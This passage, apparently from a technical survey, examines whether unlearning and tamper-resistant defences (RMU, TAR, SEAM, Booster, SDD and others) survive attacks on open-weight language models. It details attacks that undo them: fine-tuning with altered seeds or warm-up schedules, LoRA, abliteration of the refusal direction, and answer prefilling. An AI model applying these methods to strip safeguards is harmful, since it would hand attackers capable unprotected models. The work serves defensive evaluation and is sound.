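Even if a fact were perfectly removed from a model's weights, an agent with the right tools could still look it up. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method NPO to make models forget the contents of certain books and facts about public figures. On the books, the score fell from 37.9 to 9.7, then rose to 29.8 when the model could use tools such as web search. On the public figures, it fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 with tools, higher than the original model's score without them.

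This recovery differs from a relearning attack because the answers come from outside the model, but it means that a test of the model alone can miss what the same model will do as an agent. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods in agents, similarly criticizes weight-editing methods for relying on the assumption that a plain question-and-answer test reveals all remaining knowledge.

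Chen and colleagues tried to close the gap with RL. They let the unlearned model use tools in simulated environments, rewarded it for declining to answer questions about the forbidden topic, and penalised it for searching for the answer or revealing it. On the public figures, this lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. But they assumed an adversary who controls the prompts and tools but does not change the weights. Someone who downloads the model can train it further, and Hahm and colleagues found that even harmless agentic training usually weakens refusals.

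Tools are a smaller problem for someone trying to suppress agentic skill than for someone trying to remove knowledge. A model that can no longer format a tool call can follow instructions in its prompt, and a scaffold can instruct it to check its work, but neither supplies good judgement about what to do after an unexpected error.

### What this predicts for agentic skill

If a model has already learned to act as an agent, unlearning will probably only hide the skill, and a short training run will bring it back. The closest direct evidence comes from a theorem-proving model that Chung and colleagues retrained. It regained most of its ability to call tools in not many more updates than it takes to undo RMU. But that model had lost the skill by accident, and calling tools is only one part of being an agent.

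A developer could test the prediction by running RMU with agent trajectories as the forget data and ordinary conversations as the retain data. None of these studies did so. A list of tools or a block of terminal output is easy to recognise, so the model might well learn to produce gibberish whenever one appears in its input. But this would be another switch, which an attacker could try to avoid by presenting the tools in a different format, or disable with a few dozen updates.

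The analogy weakens when developers have to choose what to remove. They can list hazardous facts, or at least collect the papers that contain them, but agentic skill is spread across many tasks. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP for their experiment partly because it included questions that test skill. They also note that their method would not work for an ability such as coding, because practice on some coding tasks helps with others. If an agent improves on new tasks after retraining, their test can't show whether the skill was hidden or the model has just learned it.

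Removing a skill may also do more damage. When Li and colleagues used the earlier version of RMU to unlearn international and professional law, the model's jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics lowered its mathematics score only from 34.6% to 33.5%. The harm thus depends on how much the two subjects have in common, and agentic skill has a lot in common with what a chatbot needs.

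Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays suggest that skills added late, by fine-tuning, might be removed more completely than those learned in pretraining. That is little help to a developer who never wanted an agent and can simply skip the agentic fine-tuning. The harder problem is removing the ability the model already learned in pretraining.

A skill the model never learned is a different case, because there is nothing to uncover. As a control, Deeb and Roger trained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on four-fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest. A missing skill is easier to replace than missing facts, because the attacker must supply every fact but can teach a skill without examples of every task that uses it. Even so, Qu's toy experiments suggest that teaching a missing skill takes more training than drawing on skills the model already has.

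## Training against a simulated attacker: TAR

RMU trains a model to do badly on hazardous questions, but its objective doesn't account for later fine-tuning. Before release, a developer could instead fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how much hazardous capability returns, and adjust the original until the attack stops working.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this as a way to make a pretrained model no better a starting point for a harmful task than random weights. They define the advantage of starting from the pretrained weights $\theta$, for an attacker with $n$ training examples, as

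$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of training procedures the attacker can try, $D_n$ is the attacker's data and $\theta^r$ is a set of random weights. If $\mathcal{E}_n$ is zero or below, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model.

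TAR trains the model with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the model does worse on the harmful task after that training, while preserving performance on a wanted task. Over many repetitions, the weights move to a point from which harmful training makes little progress.

In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues tried to make BERT-tiny, a very small language model, able to identify people's professions from their professional biographies but not their gender. Even an attacker who tried 50 combinations of training settings did no better at identifying gender than with a randomly initialised model. Without the inner loop, which simulates the attack, the protection disappeared. Sixteen simulated steps were enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps, which suggested that a short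 simulation might protect against a much longer attack. But the simulated and real attacks used the same task, which had only two possible answers.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mainly used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to suppress the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures.

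TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to survive fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, the safeguard is Random Mapping, a relative of RMU that assigns each token its own random vector and pushes the model's activations towards it in every layer. On its own, Random Mapping lowers the hazardous-biology score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks bring it back up to 61.6% on average.

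The second stage repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text, with a data source and learning rate drawn from a small set of simulated attackers.
2. Measure on separate hazardous text how well the safeguard has survived.
3. Work out which change to the weights would have made it survive better.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects ordinary ability, and throw the attacked copy away.

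The objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

The first part measures the safeguard after the attack, on hazardous text $D_{\text{TR}}$. The second applies to the model before the attack, rewarding correct prediction of harmless text and penalising any change in the activations from their values after the first stage. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these parts. In biology, raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered the average score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

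Step 3 is the difficult one, because the developer can change only the starting weights $\theta$, whereas the loss depends on the weights $\theta_K$ that the attacker reaches after $K$ steps. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\, \nabla_{\theta_K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K),$$

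where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Each factor describes how a small change in the weights before a step carries through to the weights after it. Computing the product for billions of parameters means working backwards through all 64 steps, which takes far too much memory. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed displacement. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones, as if every factor were the identity matrix.

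Suppose that $\eta H$ is 0.01 along some direction. Over 64 steps, the true effect of a change in that direction shrinks to $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, of its original size, but the approximation counts it in full. Effects shrink more in directions with stronger curvature, so the approximation can also get their relative sizes wrong. However, it needs only the attacked weights, regardless of how they were produced, which is an advantage for other kinds of attack.

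Tamirisa and colleagues also save time by using each simulated attack more than once. They treat the weights after, say, every fourth step as the result of a shorter attack, so one run of 64 steps provides attacks of many lengths.

### Why the choice of loss mattered

Henderson and colleagues' outer loop tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same with a large language model, the model learned a shortcut in which the loss rose sharply during the first few simulated steps and then fell. Any attacker who kept training would therefore succeed.

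They replaced that target with entropy, so that after the simulated attack the model would be as unsure as possible about the next token of hazardous text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its highest possible entropy is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, which occurs when the model gives every token the same probability. With this target, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In one real attack, entropy stayed near the maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. The same attack succeeded in fewer than 20 steps on a model protected by an older unlearning method.

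In a talk also called *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) said it was surprising that the method worked at all on large language models. Mazeika recalled that Llama 2's safeguards resisted adversarial prompts well, but a couple of fine-tuning steps had been enough to remove them.

### The developers' own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 SFT attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the chemistry and cybersecurity models, with 500 training steps per attack by default. The attacks varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size. Two in each set used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives average scores across the attacks, each run with three random seeds. Random guessing would score 25%.

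| Subject | Unprotected model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

General knowledge here means the MMLU subjects unrelated to the suppressed one. TAR lowered scores on these subjects by 10.6 points on average, and RMU lowered them by less than two.

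TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks with harmful conversations, adversarial prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, they succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the ordinary one (14.7%). A safeguard that only makes a chatbot decline agentic work would resemble this version of TAR more than the one for hazardous knowledge.

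The protection also depended on which attacks the developers had trained against. An earlier version of the biology model was vulnerable to a two-phase attack that combined harmless and hazardous texts, and its average score afterwards was 58.7%. When the developers added a similar attack to the simulated ones, the score fell to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Fine-tuning with LoRA, or with some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't used, still weakened the final version's protection.

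When TAR does resist an attack, the model loses its general knowledge too, so the name "self-destructing" fits. Honest users could therefore ruin their own model if their data happened to include some of the suppressed material. Fine-tuning on economics texts worked normally, raising the economics score by five points and leaving the hazardous-biology score near 30%. But an agentic version would suppress tool calls, terminal output and error messages, which appear in much ordinary programming data.

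### Changing the seed, the schedule or the data

The claimed resistance fell from as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps in the first version of TAR to hundreds in the current one. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the published biology model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

They first repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. Each attack now exceeded 60% in at least one of five runs. An attacker needs only one success, so the best of five runs measures security more fairly than the average. Replacing the custom training code with Hugging Face's widely used trainer generally made the attacks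 more reliable.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why some runs failed. In those runs, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting updates wrecked the model. They applied a standard remedy, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps (warm-up) and lowering it gradually afterwards. The original attack had used 30 warm-up steps and then a constant rate. With the new schedule, the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR therefore seems to depend partly on gradients exploding at the start of training, which is close to the problem the entropy loss was meant to fix.

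Using the same schedule, Qi and colleagues also recovered much of the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning the model only on the harmless biology texts that TAR had used to preserve ordinary ability. The knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights, as it does after RMU.

They also found more damage than the general-knowledge scores had shown. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks. The model often wrote nonsense, even in answer to simple biology questions. Its developers had set out to suppress biology knowledge. Suppressing agentic skill, which overlaps with coding much more than biology does, would probably do at least as much damage.

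### The reply, and a later test

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the data, and found why their first tests had missed this. Hugging Face's data-loading software had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during training. Qi and colleagues had found a separate flaw in the first release, in which rewording the prompt format was enough to raise the model's score above 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed this by removing hazardous material that had slipped into the harmless training data.

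They maintain that the protection holds for 500 steps against nearly all their attacks, regardless of data order. This claim is compatible with the seed results, which came from 1,000-step runs. But none of their 26 biology attacks uses the 100-step warm-up that Qi and colleagues found so effective, so their reply does not address the most damaging criticism.

Later measurements by Rosati and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the figure of 500 steps. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAR failed after about 66 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, when the hazardous-biology score reached 63.8%. RMU had lasted 30 steps at that rate. TAR also lasted about 66 steps at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is between the two rates that the simulated biology attackers had used. It lasted longer at lower rates, failing after 126 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and still holding after 510 steps at $10^{-6}$, with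 a score of 30.7%. The base model differed slightly from the original, which may explain part of the gap.

These numbers also fit Che and colleagues' earlier finding that TAR largely resists attacks of up to 16 steps. A competent attacker, then, needs roughly twice as many steps to undo TAR as to undo RMU, or somewhat more at low learning rates. An attacker can very easily afford that many steps, and may also train for longer or use methods that involve no training.

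### Rehearsing an agentic attack

None of these studies simulated an attacker who trains an agent. In principle, a developer could keep TAR's cycle and replace the 64 SFT steps with an RL run. After each run, the developer would measure how well the trained copy performs on new tasks and adjust the original model. Because TAR approximates the gradient, the developer would not need to differentiate through tool calls or test results.

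However, if the simulated attacker used only RL, GRPO would have nothing to learn from once the safeguard pushed the copy's success rate to zero, and the developer would be training against an attack that no longer changed the model. The simulated attack therefore has to begin with SFT on trajectories, as a real one would, and continue with RL.

The loss would also need rethinking. High entropy on hazardous biology makes a model useless for biology, and high entropy on the next command after an error message would also make it useless for helping a programmer fix the error. The simulated attackers would have to vary in their tools, scaffolds and types of task as well as in learning rate. TAR is sensitive even to the order of its examples, which is a poor sign for a defence that must handle that much variety.

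### What the rehearsal would cost

This rough estimate compares the compute needed for one SFT update in TAR with that for one RL update for an agent of the same size. Tamirisa and colleagues used batches of 64 examples. They cut at least one of their biology datasets into pieces of 256 tokens, and the estimate assumes that length for every example. For RL, it uses the 128 rollouts per update from Song and colleagues' software agent and assumes an average of 32,768 tokens per rollout, including the tools' replies. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An RL run must also produce or read each token, which takes about two more.

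| | SFT update in TAR | RL update for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or rollouts | 64 | 128 |
| Tokens in each | 256 | 32,768 |
| Tokens in total | 16,384 | 4.2 million |
| Operations per parameter per token | 6 | 8 |
| Operations for 8 billion parameters | $7.9 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

On these assumptions, one RL update takes about 340 times as much hardware time as one SFT update. Hardware is usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it. If it is five times less efficient, the ratio rises to about 680. The estimate leaves out the extra time for attention over long contexts and the computers that run the tools.

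TAR's 750 cycles of 64 steps come to 48,000 simulated updates. With SFT, these would take about ten hours on the eight A100 processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used, if the processors ran at 40% of peak speed. With RL, they would take at least 149 days and cost roughly $57,000 to $115,000, assuming $2 per processor-hour. A company that trains its own models can afford that, although the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

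Time is the bigger obstacle. Each update in an attack depends on the one before, and each cycle starts from the weights the previous cycle produced. Extra processors can therefore shorten an update but can't run updates in parallel. Every RL update must also wait for its slowest rollouts to finish compiling code and running tests. At ten minutes per update, 48,000 updates take 333 days. At ninety minutes, the limit Song and colleagues set for a rollout, they would take more than eight years.

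A developer could shorten each simulated attack from 64 updates to 8, which would cut the total to 42 days at ten minutes per update. But when Tamirisa and colleagues tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the protection lasted longer with each increase, so shortening the attacks would probably weaken the defence.

Simulating only the SFT stage, with recorded trajectories, would take less compute. If these are as long as the rollouts above, each update would take about 128 times as much compute as one of TAR's, but it would not require running tools or waiting for rollouts. A model that resisted this stage might also resist RL, because its success rate would stay near zero. The trajectories that Shen and colleagues published would supply the data.

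## Later defences under longer attacks and attacks without training

TAR's training simulates attacks of 64 steps, but a real attacker can train the downloaded model for as long as they like. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, most from 2025 or later, and tested six of them against long attacks.

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either one. Twelve of the fifteen defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, allow that learning but make the model's general ability collapse as it learns. Zloczower and colleagues call the first approach anchoring and the second self-destruction. They class TAR as anchoring because its objective rewards resistance, even though TAR models also tend to lose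 their general knowledge under attack.

### Defences that block learning

Vaccine, Booster and VAA extend ordinary safety training, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during this training so that its refusals will survive the similar disturbance that harmful fine-tuning causes. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step improves its harmful answers.

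Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) designed *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA) to focus on the refusals that are easiest to lose. They fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples and recorded which of its refusals turned into harmful answers. Many of the same refusals failed whatever the fine-tuning task was, so a developer can identify the weak ones before release. VAA splits the safety data into a weak group and a strong group and trains more on whichever group the model currently handles worse. It also shifts the weights during training in the direction that hurts the chosen group most, so that the model learns to refuse even when its weights are slightly damaged. VAA is intended for fine-tuning services, where a company runs the training and the attacker supplies only the data.

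### Defences that make the model collapse

SEAM comes from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025). It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers, $g_h$, points against the gradient for ordinary answers, $g_b$. If an attacker then takes a training step with learning rate $\eta$ to improve harmful answers, the loss on ordinary answers changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

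When the two gradients oppose each other, their product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

In one test, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to train a model on seven categories of harm, then attacked it with data from the other categories. The strongest attack lowered the protected model's average on four general tests from 50.9% to 26.6%. The same attack left an unprotected model at 48.9%, so SEAM caused the drop. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected model still reached 94.4% accuracy on a sentiment task, compared with 94.0% for the unprotected model. But Wang and colleagues' standard attack lasted only 250 steps.

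*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue by repeating the word "error". After an attack with 500 harmful examples, 11.3% of a protected Gemma2-9B's answers were harmful, compared with 65.5% for an unprotected model. However, the protected model's rate was 2.5% after 300 examples and 7.2% after 400, so the defence was already weakening when the test stopped.

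*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only ordinary SFT. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying is paired with a short biography of a novelist. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers must then make those well-written answers less likely, which should damage the model's writing in general. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score of a protected Llama-2-7B-chat from 47.0% to 29.3%, while after harmless fine-tuning the score was 49.1%. SDD relies on the damage spreading from harmful requests to all other requests, but its training objective does not enforce this.

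### Four models of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues reduce all fifteen methods to four templates for the training loss, each built around a simplified attacker:

- **Stable surroundings.** The developer looks for weights that stay safe under any small change to the weights or activations. Vaccine and VAA do this.
- **Removed information.** The developer scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, leaving harmful training little to work with. RepNoise is the main example.
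- **Look-ahead.** The developer simulates an attack and trains on its outcome, as in TAR, Booster and CTRAP.
- **Coupling.** The developer ties progress on harmful answers to losses elsewhere, as in SEAM and SDD.

The look-ahead template can produce either a blocking defence or a collapsing one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h).$$

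Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, $D_h$ is a set of harmful examples, and $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack. The term $R$ penalises what the developer does not want in $\theta'$, which is progress towards harmful answers in Booster and the ability to hold an ordinary conversation in CTRAP.

All four templates protect the model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack. SEAM, for example, makes the two gradients conflict at the released weights, but the attacker's hundredth step starts from different weights, where the gradients may no longer conflict. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would weaken with further training. They tested this prediction because a defence could instead steer the attacker towards weights that are hard to train away from.

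### The attack that kept going

They applied Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SAM-unlearning trains a model to forget while perturbing its weights, so that the forgetting will survive small changes to them. They deliberately kept the attack simple, using LoRA to train each model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

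The researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. A separate model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful the answer was for the harmful request. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

In all 72 defended runs, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, as it did without a defence, so the delays were often short.

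The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look more uniformly weak than they were, because it includes rises as small as 0.022. These four runs, all at the highest learning rate, show how much the outcomes differed:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
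| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, producing a model both more harmful and more capable than the one released. CTRAP reduced the attacked model's capability somewhat but came nowhere near making it collapse. On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a defence that makes the model collapse than one that blocks the attack, and the attacked model was not much better than guessing.

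VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, where harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the protected model's capability at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. A developer who wants people to use the model would find that loss hard to accept. The result also doesn't show that VAA would withstand a longer attack.

The experiment has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, and all the attacks used the same dataset and objective. The longer runs repeated the same 9,000 examples, so they don't show what more varied data would do. Zloczower and colleagues built the protected models themselves and had to adapt SAM-unlearning to a new task, so other versions might do better. They did not test SEAM or any defence from the removed-information template.

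### Letting the attacker search

Zloczower and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the length of training. A real attacker can try many other settings and keep the best result. Casper and colleagues note that developers have little infrastructure for this kind of test. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues built a toolkit for it in *TamperBench* (2026). They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of them defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth.

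For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. Larger models were no more resistant. In a smaller trial, an attack with just 64 harmful examples raised the harmfulness of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models and repeated the search. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks on SDD and Booster was within 0.04 of the undefended level. The limit on lost ability excludes any attack that triggers a collapse, so the attacks on SDD made the model harmful while leaving its general ability mostly intact, which SDD is meant to prevent.

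The same search shows why defences can look strong in their developers' own tests. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength attacks, which anyone who has downloaded the weights could attempt, no version of Booster kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models.

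They also found that an undefended model can collapse under careless training. When they dropped the limit on lost ability and searched only for maximum harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A collapse is therefore weak evidence of a defence's effect unless the same attack leaves an undefended model working, as it did in SEAM's own tests.

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tried to summarise a whole attack in one number. Every 100 steps, they multiplied a model's safety, measured as its error rate on hazardous biology questions, by its general accuracy, then added up the results over a 500-step attack. Of eleven models, the TAR version of Llama 3 scored lowest because its general accuracy was so low. This measure is unfair to collapsing defences, because a model that works normally until it is attacked and then stops working gets a low score, even though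 the attacker ends up with nothing useful.

### Attacks without training

SEAM, a collapsing defence, is triggered by training, so an attacker who doesn't train the model never sets it off. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that require no training. One, called abliteration, removes the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. The other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. The attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

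TAR was generally more resistant than SEAM. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration succeeded against SEAM on 73% to 96% of harmful requests. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because a request counted as a success if any of many variants of the attack worked. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports that attacks without training greatly increased harmful answers, including on a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

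Kuo and colleagues also ran an ordinary fine-tuning attack, which succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% of the time against the unprotected model. If SEAM had made the model collapse, its answers would have been useless and few would have counted as harmful. The high success rate therefore conflicts with the results of SEAM's developers. Kuo and colleagues trained their version on different data, which may explain some of the difference. If so, the defence is sensitive to how a developer builds it.

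Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's approach to abliteration. During safety training, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make them less likely. On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%, and adding it to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%. On its own, ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

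ART did nothing against fine-tuning when used alone. The best combination on Llama-3.1-8B was TAR with ART, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing safeguards against a much longer list of changes, including pruning, quantization and merging with other models, and finds that current safeguards typically fail across the changes on that list.

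Attacks without training matter most when a model can already do agentic work and has only been trained to refuse it, because removing the refusal immediately gives the attacker a working agent. If the skill is missing, the attacker still has to train the model.

### Delay and collapse in agentic training

None of these studies used agent trajectories, so their bearing on agentic training is an inference. The most direct one concerns length. Song and colleagues' SFT stage took at most about 1,200 updates. The first pass over the data in Zloczower and colleagues' attack took 1,125 steps, and most of their defended models had become noticeably more harmful by then. A defence that only delays learning would probably give way during the supervised stage, before RL began. (All these attacks used SFT. Harmful RL is a different problem, which a defence called TokenBuncher addresses directly.)

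Delaying an attacker would be more useful if the extra training had to consist of agentic updates, which process many more tokens. Zloczower and colleagues cut their examples at 512 tokens, so their whole attack processed at most about 14 million tokens. Four RL updates of the size assumed in the cost estimate for TAR would exceed that. But if the protection holds only near the released weights, an attacker could first move the model away from them by training on short texts, which takes less compute, and then train on agentic trajectories. A developer who measures resistance only with full agentic runs would then overestimate the compute an attacker needs.

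Collapsing defences look more promising against agent training, because an agent needs its general ability intact. Someone who wants one harmful answer can ask again when the model writes nonsense, but an agent's mistakes build up. An agent that takes the right action 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the defence lowers its accuracy to 97%, that falls to about 5%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the true drop would be smaller. Still, a loss of ability that a chatbot's users would barely notice could ruin an agent, so a defence might not need to cause a total collapse.

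SEAM's success on categories of harm left out of its training is also encouraging, because a developer cannot foresee every task an attacker might choose. But those categories all involve answering requests that the model should refuse. Repairing software and booking a flight have less in common, so training a model to do one might not trigger a trap built around the other.

Such a trap would be harder to set for agentic skill than for harmful answers. SEAM works only if the unwanted training conflicts with ordinary ability, and agentic skill overlaps heavily with ordinary ability. Wang and colleagues separated gradients that had looked similar in the original model, so the overlap may not rule out the approach. If the separation failed, however, the trap would either not work or also be triggered by harmless users.

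The attacker could also mix ordinary data with the trajectories. When harmful examples made up 20% of the training data, SEAM's general scores hardly changed, at 50.8%, and its harmfulness score was only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. SEAM was therefore blocking the harmful learning without degrading the model's general abilities. That protection might not last under a longer attack, since Wang and colleagues' standard attack is less than a tenth as long as the one Zloczower and colleagues used. An attacker who watches the general scores can also stop training or change the mixture as soon as they fall.

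An attacker who uses agentic training also learns sooner that the model has been damaged. A reward for passing a project's tests falls as soon as the model can no longer write working code. In training on harmful answers, the loss can keep falling while the model's other abilities disappear, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts those answers.

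## Blocking a skill the model does not yet have: SOPHON and gradient sealing

A developer who has never trained a chatbot as an agent has less to remove than RMU's developers had, and aims to stop other people from adding the skill later. The problems of removing a skill and blocking it overlap, because a chatbot such as Golubev and colleagues' Qwen model already has some agentic ability. But most of that model's skill came with later training, so a defence against conversion has to make that training fail.

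Computer vision researchers worked on a version of this problem first. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys methods that train a model to do well in one domain and badly in another. Most of these methods address only the model as released. In *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning a classifier protected in this way raised its accuracy in the forbidden domain from 10.3% to 84.4%. The paper proposes a stricter standard, non-fine-tunable learning, with two main goals. Intactness means that the protected model still does its original job. Non-fine-tunability means that fine-tuning it for a restricted domain takes at least about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

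### How SOPHON works

SOPHON starts from a finished model with weights $\theta$ and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tune}}\big[\mathcal{L}_A(\text{tune}(\theta))\big] + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_S(\theta),$$

where "tune" is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set the attacker might use, $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the error in the restricted domain and $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the error in the original domain. The first term rewards high error after fine-tuning, the second rewards low error before it, and $\mu$ sets the balance.

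The algorithm alternates between the two terms in a cycle much like TAR's, which it repeats 800 times by default. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on restricted data for 50 steps and adds up the copy's errors after each step. It then changes the original weights to raise that total, using the same shortcut for the gradient. In a separate step, SOPHON trains the original model on its ordinary task to repair any damage. The simulated attacks vary in learning rate and batch size, and some first replace the copy's last layer with random weights, as a real attacker might.

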